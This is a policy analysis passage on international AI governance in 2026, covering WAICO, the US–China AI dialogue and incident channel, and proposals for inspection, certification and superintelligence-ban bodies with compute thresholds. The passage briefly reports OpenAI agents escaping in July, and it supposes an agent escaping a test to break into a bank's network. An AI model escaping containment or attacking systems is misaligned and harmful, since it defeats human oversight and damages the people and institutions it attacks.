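WAICO may not yet exist in law. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reports from a foreign ministry briefing on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. The ministry's spokesman was still talking about preparations for the organisation then. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but also as the date the Russian government's decree accepting it takes effect, so the date may apply only to Russia. The Chinese government keeps the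 official record of acceptances, so it will know when enough countries have joined.

### Who joined and who stayed away

Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among the first signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* matches those counts and adds Nicaragua. None of the first 37 signatories belongs to the OECD. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU country are not among them, and neither is Ghana, although it is the kind of country WAICO is supposed to help.

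China had hoped for a wider group. On the day it proposed the organisation, or soon after, its deputy foreign minister held a round table with representatives of more than 30 countries. They included Germany, South Korea and Qatar, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). None of the three was among the first 37 to sign.

Several members, however, also take part in other international AI initiatives. South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement and Finland's declaration. Kenya is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, Brazil adheres to the OECD principles, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. For these governments, joining WAICO seems to be a way to get Chinese help while keeping their other ties.

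### Help for poorer countries or influence for Beijing

Xi presents the organisation as an answer to developing countries' calls for a larger role in AI. Li argued in 2025 that AI governance was too fragmented and that a few countries and companies should not have the technology to themselves. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

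China has a good case on membership. Most of the countries that joined WAICO had little say in the G7's code of conduct or the Council of Europe's treaty, and training and shared technology are useful to governments that have neither. Its argument about fragmentation is weaker, because WAICO adds another organisation. WAICO could reduce fragmentation by carrying out decisions made at the UN, as its members say they want, but the UN has not yet made any for it to implement.

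Critics see the organisation as a Chinese bid for influence. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls it a step by Beijing "to institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technologies. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, gave this reading some support when he said that membership would help to promote Russian technology in foreign markets. China has much more AI to sell than Russia, and shared technical standards could help China sell it.

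Suppose WAICO members adopted a standard for medical software that Chinese models already met. A hospital that had built its system on DeepSeek's model could comply easily, but would find it expensive to switch to an American supplier later. It might still be better off than with no standard. The United States wants a similar advantage, since the Trump administration's strategy includes selling more American AI to allies. The fairest test of WAICO will be whether its members can adopt a standard that Chinese companies dislike.

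### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the first formal results on AI. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

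The Chinese government confirmed the main points but described them differently. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the US wording, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports. The difference could matter because a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could suggest that only the most advanced systems count, while a cheap agent that disabled a power grid would also be an AI incident on almost any definition.

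Neither government has explained which incidents it would report. Berkowitz noted in September that it was also unclear what kinds of notification they would give each other.

Trump played down the agreement almost immediately. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up the technology to China. Gan's model of a pause assumes a lead of only six months. A country that believes its lead is twice that long will see less reason to accept limits, even if it is wrong.

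### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

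The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the exchange that the White House promised by November. If it was, the first round of the dialogue took up only part of that hour, because the leaders also had to discuss trade and Iran.

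Afterwards the two sides again described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision and no autonomy for AI in "major military actions". In the account from China's state news agency, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that agreement to other weapons, but without a shared text neither country can hold the other to it.

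The rivalry over chips continued throughout. The United States had announced new restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What an incident channel can do

Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working 71 days later. To match that pace, the AI channel would have had to be working by 5 December 2026. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi chartered in May took longer and held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the Board's pace, the AI channel would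 open around the end of March 2027.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's network. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might suspect the US government. A quick message from Washington that the breach was an accident could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

But Washington could use the line only if it knew about the accident. OpenAI took about ten days to notice that its agents had escaped in July, and no US federal law clearly required it to tell anyone. Beijing might also not believe what Washington told it. Washington could prove its account by handing over the agent's records, but these might reveal what the best American models can do, which Trump does not want to share.

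A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Trump and Xi did also agree in September to improve communication between their armed forces.

The channel is still worth having. It costs little, needs no inspectors, and the two governments can use it while they disagree about nearly everything else. If it became routine, officials would also learn what the other side considers an incident, which they would need to know before negotiating a stronger agreement.

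### Many forums or one

The three efforts overlap in purpose and have very different members.

| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Open to 193; 163 sent delegations | 38 signatories | 2 |
| Who is missing | Nobody has to be | The United States and every EU country | Everyone else |
| Time taken | 21 months from commitment to first meeting | Nearly 12 months from proposal to signature | Two months from agreement to the Shenzhen meeting |
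| Result by early December 2026 | A co-chairs' summary | A founding agreement that members have begun to ratify | Announcements, with no public joint text on AI |

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines whether this kind of division is a problem. One central body could carry more political weight than several small ones, and it would save money, especially for poorer countries that cannot send experts to every meeting. Between July 2026 and June 2027, a government that wants to follow AI diplomacy has to cover Geneva, Shanghai, the General Assembly, Bridgetown, New York and Geneva again. Germany can do this easily, but Togo may have to send the same official each time.

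When several forums exist, countries can also take an issue to the one most likely to give them what they want, which scholars call forum shopping. In the 1980s, for example, the United States and other rich countries were dissatisfied with the UN agency responsible for intellectual property, so they moved the subject into trade talks. The resulting agreement took effect in 1995 and was enforceable through trade penalties. Developing countries had to accept it to get the other benefits of joining the World Trade Organization.

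Countries are doing something similar with AI, though so far they mostly choose forums in order to avoid rules. The United States can vote against the UN's panel and still cite its dialogue with China as evidence that it cooperates. China can likewise cite WAICO, where neither the United States nor any EU country is there to ask about Chinese models.

Conflicting standards are a smaller problem at present because few international AI standards are binding, but the problem could grow. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes. If the two groups tested the same agent differently and reached opposite results, a Kenyan regulator would have to choose between them, and a company could insist on whichever result it preferred.

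### What fragmentation protects

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also found good arguments against a single body. It might be slow, and hard to change if its founders designed it badly. It would have to choose between strict rules that drive countries away and weak ones that keep them in. They concluded that being locked into a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and advised governments to watch whether the existing bodies were learning to work together.

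The OECD's definition of AI passed into European law and the Council of Europe's treaty without any central authority ordering it. Writing about climate policy in 2011, the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of institutions could adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty, and that countries could make progress on one part of the problem while other parts were stuck.

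Having separate bodies also makes it less likely that all AI diplomacy will fail at once. If all of it had run through the UN, American opposition could have stopped most of it in 2025. Instead, the safety institutes kept testing and the summits continued. If three forums each had an even chance of achieving nothing, and those chances were independent, all three would fail only one time in eight. The chances are not fully independent, though, because a serious quarrel over chips or Taiwan could end the US–China dialogue, turn WAICO into an anti-American club and paralyse the UN Dialogue within the same month.

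Having many forums is most useful for work that any willing group can do, such as developing tests or training officials. It helps much less with a limit on frontier models, which needs both the United States and China to take part, whichever forum adopts it.

### Who loses when the UN comes late

Smaller groups had already written most of the important texts by the time the UN held its first Dialogue. The OECD's principles were seven years old, the EU had passed its AI Act and the Council of Europe had opened its treaty for signature. Countries that joined the discussion in Geneva can copy or ignore these texts but cannot easily renegotiate them.

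AI governance may follow the same path as cybercrime. Many countries had no part in writing the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention. Russia campaigned for a UN alternative, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The countries left out of the first treaty now have one they helped negotiate, but the result is two treaties on the same crimes with different human rights safeguards.

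An earlier start at the UN might have produced a shared form for reporting incidents or a common list of contacts, but probably not a body with real powers. The Biden administration was friendlier to the UN than its successor and signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but even its negotiators would not accept a text that covered American companies by default.

Countries that buy AI from abroad and belong to few of the smaller groups have the most to lose. Ghana has a seat at the UN Dialogue, which does not make rules. It was not among WAICO's first 37 signatories, it cannot yet join the Council of Europe's treaty, and it has no part in the US–China channel. If the United States and China warned each other about a dangerous flaw in a model, their agreement would not require either to tell a hospital in Ghana that used the model.

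The United States may also lose something by staying out. The White House worries that Chinese companies shape international standards, but it has left 38 countries to discuss standards in Shanghai without American representatives. Staying out is defensible because joining might have lent the organisation credibility, but it would be easier to defend if Washington offered those countries an alternative with comparable help.

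Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has proposed that governments be able to switch off an AI system they have bought, as a condition of sale. This protection would not depend on any of these forums. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse and lose little business. Refusing would be much harder if dozens of governments put the same clause in their contracts.

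## Proposals for an intergovernmental AI body

The UN Dialogue, the Shanghai organisation and the US–China channel have no power to inspect a data centre or penalise a government that breaks its commitments. Researchers have designed several bodies that would have such powers. The best known are an inspection agency like the IAEA, an organisation that audits national regulators as ICAO does, a joint laboratory like CERN, and a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

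| | Inspection agency | Certification of regulators | Joint laboratory | Coalition against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | States that want advanced chips | States that want to trade in AI | The United States and its allies, in one version | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| What triggers a duty | A training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP | A training run above about 10²⁴ FLOP, or a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips | Membership | A training run above 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of more than 16 top-end chips |
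| What inspectors check | National rules, data centres and chips | National laws and regulators | Nothing outside the laboratory | Chips, chip factories, training code and research |
| Who decides on a breach | The agency reports it and, on the IAEA model, the UN Security Council acts | The organisation withdraws the certificate | The members | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Sanction | No more advanced chips | Loss of markets and chip supplies | Exclusion | Economic sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
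| Why a state would join | Chips and help with using AI | Access to markets | A share in models it could not afford alone | Assurance that rivals have stopped, and continued use of chips |

### An inspection agency and its bargain

Belfield proposes a bargain for AI like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accept inspections in return for help with the technology. An International AI Agency would help countries use AI and would certify their rules for frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with this certification could import the most advanced chips.

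Suppose Brazil wants 50,000 AI chips for a new data centre. It would first have to require developers to notify a regulator before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the intergovernmental agency would check that the regulator could enforce the rule. An international register would list each chip by number, and auditors would make random visits to look for missing chips. If Brazil hid a training run or let chips disappear, exporters would stop supplying it.

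Random visits could miss a secret run that starts and finishes between them, since 50,000 chips at full efficiency would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. Belfield therefore suggests that the largest data centres also send auditors continuous, anonymised reports on their chip use.

The bargain suits countries like Brazil, which have to buy chips from abroad. It gives the United States much less reason to join, because American companies design most AI chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect Brazil but not the United States or China, which have most of the leading developers. Even without the exemption, either country could veto action against itself in the Security Council.

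China may also dislike an agreement that grew out of American export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, says such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may undermine the countries that impose them. It favours a UN-centred framework.

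### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Many people object that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Researchers also disagree. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Supporters usually reply that countries can join an agency for different reasons, as some joined the IAEA mainly to get nuclear technology. This answers the objection well for an agency that offers chips to countries that follow its rules, but poorly for a ban, which offers much less to a government that sees no danger.

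Hatz describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. If so, an AI treaty would need Washington and Beijing to agree about the danger, but may not need worldwide agreement.

Critics also object that AI is software, and advocates answer that inspectors would track chips. Belfield notes that each good subject to nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Tracking chips addresses the objection for large training runs but not for finished models, and it becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

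The last objection is that the IAEA failed, because four countries have nuclear weapons besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it, so those cases mostly show the limits of a treaty that countries can leave or decline to join. Iraq's secret programme was a clearer failure of inspection, and the agency responded by agreeing to use intelligence from governments, with strict limits on which staff could see it. It now has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

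The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the world has gained only four extra nuclear powers in more than half a century. That is a fairly good record, but it would be terrible for a ban on superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues consider even one such system as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

### Certifying regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would inspect governments instead of companies. Each country would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The organisation would check whether the country had the right laws and could enforce them, and if so would certify the country as a whole. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

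Aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country does not meet ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if the licences meet those standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, also publicly lists countries with weak controls.

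Foreign auditors would question each country's regulator and would not need to examine the newest models, so most company secrets would stay in the country. Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the intergovernmental body to monitor their companies, but would still have to impose any fines themselves.

Its sanctions work only if enough markets enforce them. Suppose meeting the standards costs a country 4 units a year, and it loses 1 unit for each of ten equal markets that shut it out. Ignoring any safety benefits, the country gains by joining only if at least five markets enforce the rules. If six do, and a country that accounts for three of them then leaves, exclusion from the remaining three would cost only 3 units, less than meeting the standards, so other members may leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that a few important departures could set off such a cascade.

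### What happens when a regulator fails its audit

Norland, an imaginary country, has one frontier AI company, a data centre with 20,000 chips and a growing business in medical software. It has copied the international standards into its law. The auditors find that its regulator has never compared the data centre's records with its chip purchases, and that the company has trained a model without a licence, using 10²⁵ FLOP. At full efficiency, the data centre could have trained the model in less than six days.

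The process could stall at this first stage if Norland withheld records to protect its company. The auditors would struggle to tell whether the regulator was weak or covering something up. Letting countries keep their secrets at home makes the system easier to join, but it also makes a dishonest regulator harder to catch.

If the audit went ahead, the organisation would probably offer help first. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and ICAO later reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. Norland could use similar help to hire engineers, or let the organisation monitor the company directly.

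If Norland does neither, the organisation's board has to decide whether to withdraw its certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would help persuade those countries to join, but Norland or a close ally might hold one of the seats. The great powers also have less in common on AI than on aviation, so a dispute about Norland could easily become a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

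Once Norland loses its certificate, other members have to stop buying its AI products. If Ghana were a member and its hospital had bought discharge-letter software from Norland, the hospital would need a new supplier, even if the software had never made a mistake. Enforcement would be difficult because software does not pass through a port. A Norland model could also be a small part of a product that a company in a certified country sells under its own name. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to develop further to deal with this.

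Members might also wait for someone else to act first. To prevent that, the organisation could certify only members that write the trade bans into their own law. A country that kept buying from Norland would then risk losing its own certificate. This should work well if the banned country is small, but if it is the United States, the other members would have to choose between the American market and the organisation, and many would probably choose the market.

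Norland would have strong reasons to hire more engineers and request another audit. The same sanction would put much less pressure on the United States or China.

### How far the aviation comparison goes

Aviation resembles AI in some ways that nuclear weapons do not. Private companies run most of it, it crosses borders every day, and its rules have adapted as the technology went from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. Aviation investigators keep accident inquiries separate from legal liability, so pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them. AI companies have more to fear from reporting, as OpenAI did when Australia considered whether the Medicare breach was a crime.

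Aviation rules also provide for system failures. In late 2026 bad data disrupted American radar and radio links and led to the longest nationwide halt to flights since September 2001. More than 3,500 planes in the air still landed safely, because controllers had fallback procedures. An equivalent rule for AI could require hospitals to have another way to write discharge letters if a model is unavailable for 18 days.

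The comparison with aviation also has weak points. An airline that neglects safety risks its own planes and passengers, whereas an AI developer that does so may get ahead of its rivals while other people suffer the harm. A dangerous ability in a model can go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash. Regulators can estimate the risk of a flight from decades of accident records, but Al Ramiah and colleagues note that nobody has comparable data for advanced AI.

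ICAO deals only with civil aviation, and the certification scheme would likewise exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect the serious risks to arise first in civilian AI and military agreements to take longer. But a government that wanted to avoid an audit could put its frontier project under the defence ministry. ICAO has never had to stop anyone from building a more capable aircraft, so it offers little guidance for a treaty that limits how capable AI can become.

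### A joint laboratory

An international AI laboratory modeled on CERN would need no power over anyone else if it studied only safety, and its findings could help other bodies write their standards. A laboratory that built frontier models would ease the race to develop them only if its members stopped competing with it.

Belfield proposes the second kind, as a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow gradually, absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. One reason to share is cost, since Belfield estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. If a run cost $300 billion, ten equal partners would each pay $30 billion, ten times what the UN's AI fund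 has sought in total.

At that price, most countries could join only as junior partners, and the United States would probably decide most questions. Chinese leaders might see the project as an attempt to secure an American lead and speed up their own. Hatz reports that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's advantage.

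Including China from the start would answer that objection but make secrets much harder to keep. CERN can share its results because particle measurements can't be used for cyberattacks. Hatz also cites Ord's finding that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. A joint safety laboratory seems much easier to start than a joint frontier project, though it would still need access to the companies' best models.

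### The draft ban on superintelligence

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control of an Executive Council. Below it, a technical body would employ specialists and run the system from day to day. The limits on training would be:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, at the data centre |
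| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions |

R1, the model behind the Ghanaian hospital's letters, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The hospital could keep using it, because the draft preserves access to existing AI and the local firm's small adjustments would almost certainly use less than 10²² FLOP. But DeepSeek could not train another general model at that scale, and members would also restrict research into ways to train one with less compute.

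Anyone who owned a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. At full efficiency, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored group of that size could not easily break the main limit. But it could pass the 10²² threshold in about a week, so some training that needs approval could go ahead undetected.

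The draft handles rapid technical change better than most treaties do. If a new method made small training runs dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Enforcement against the two founders is less convincing. The council approves surprise inspections and decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft relies partly on each country's own intelligence services to watch the other. Against other countries, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, but members could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. That wording could allow sabotage or even force, which could start a war if the suspect state disagreed with the coalition about what it was building.

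Other countries that joined would gain access to chips under supervision, while those that stayed out would lose their supply. These new members would not have to pay into the regular budget, but they would have no vote on the council unless the founders invited them onto it. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, is a special difficulty because China would not accept it as a separate party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

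Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and concentrates computing in monitored sites. They answer that without a ban, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the monitoring all that time to prevent something nobody could yet build.

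### The proposals of 2026

Public figures made simpler proposals in 2026. Over the summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a "global standards body" and Bill Gates called for a "new global organization for AI". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged the US government to lead work on international standards for frontier models.

A standards body could range from a committee that publishes advice to an organisation like ICAO, whose findings can lead to an airline losing its routes. Hassabis's approach could start sooner than a UN body, because most of the leading companies are American and the US government could begin with a few allies. Trager and colleagues also think a small group may have to go first. But it would be hard to persuade China to accept standards written in the United States, or the Trump administration to accept the UN-centred framework favoured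 in the World Internet Conference report.

In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The evaluators would resemble the two resident inspectors that American regulators place in every commercial nuclear power plant, but AI companies could ask them to leave, which a power company cannot do.

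Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request would not commit anyone to slow down, but rivals would need such tools before they could verify a slowdown.

At the UN General Assembly the same month, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, which could impose detailed duties from the start, while Singapore proposed a framework convention, which would normally leave them for later. Singapore also wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting, as did Germany. A framework that included those two duties would be close to the hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas recommend, and Singapore already helps lead the joint tests that could support it.

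### The case against a new body

Chesterman doubts that clever design can make up for a lack of power. Neither states nor the few leading companies have much reason to hand their decisions to an international body. He also observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. If that is right, support from Amodei and Hassabis will mean more once they are responding to a draft that includes inspectors and penalties.

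Much of the work may not need a new body. Chesterman thinks courts and regulators can deal with bias and unsafe products by applying existing human rights and product liability law. He thinks the real gap is the lack of red lines, especially for AI that people could not control or contain. He would also require every system to be traceable to a person, company or state. A short treaty could set the red lines and require traceability without creating an inspectorate, though somebody would still have to check whether a system had crossed a line.

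An inspectorate could also spread the technology it is meant to control. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. An AI inspector who learned how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute could pass on the method in a conversation.

Several of the designs also depend on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if it did not. An agency that took years to negotiate might then be inspecting data centres while frontier AI was being developed elsewhere.

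These are good reasons not to found a large organisation all at once, but much weaker reasons not to create its smaller parts, several of which would be useful even without an inspectorate.

### Which parts could work first

Belfield's proposal is very different from that of Scher and colleagues, but both would proceed in stages. Belfield's agency would start with shared model tests and a chip register, and would try out inspections last. The staged version of Scher and colleagues' superintelligence ban would start with transparency and confidence-building measures between governments. The dates below are rough estimates that assume governments start work in 2027.

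| Part | What already exists | What is missing | Possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Some reporting laws and a planned US–China channel | A common definition and a list of contacts | 2027 |
| Shared testing standards | A network of institutes that has run three joint tests | Reliable access to closed models, and recognition of other countries' results | 2027–2028 |
| Chip register | Location software on more than 100,000 GPUs | Numbers for all new chips, and a record keeper that rivals trust | 2028–2029 |
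| Audits of regulators | ICAO's methods and a few AI regulators | Regulators to audit in most countries | About 2030 |
| Inspections of data centres | Basic methods for counting chips | A legal right to enter | Early 2030s |
| International sanctions | National export controls | Findings that rivals accept, and the consent of the largest markets | After inspections have proved reliable |

Governments can start exchanging incident notices before chip inspections begin because the notices don't have to wait for ratification. Inspectors are technically able to count chips today, but governments would have to let them in, and that probably requires a treaty. If negotiators agreed on one at the end of 2028 and it took the average 2.9 years to enter into force, inspections would become compulsory in late 2031.

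The early parts would also make the later ones easier. Governments would learn from incident reports which dangers to test for, and shared tests could provide a treaty trigger that both sides understand. Inspectors could use a register to check how many chips they should find in a building. Sanctions have to come last because few countries would give up trade with Norland, let alone with the United States, based on the findings of inspectors with no track record.

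Governments that start with the easy parts may stop there and claim that they have dealt with the problem. The first agreement could reduce this risk by including dates for the later stages, as Villalobos and Maas suggest for protocols.

The chip register is the hardest of the early parts to postpone. If it opened late, inspectors would have to track down every chip that companies had already sold, and some of the owners would have strong reasons to hide them. Governments can agree on a reporting form or a shared test a year late and still start using it at once.
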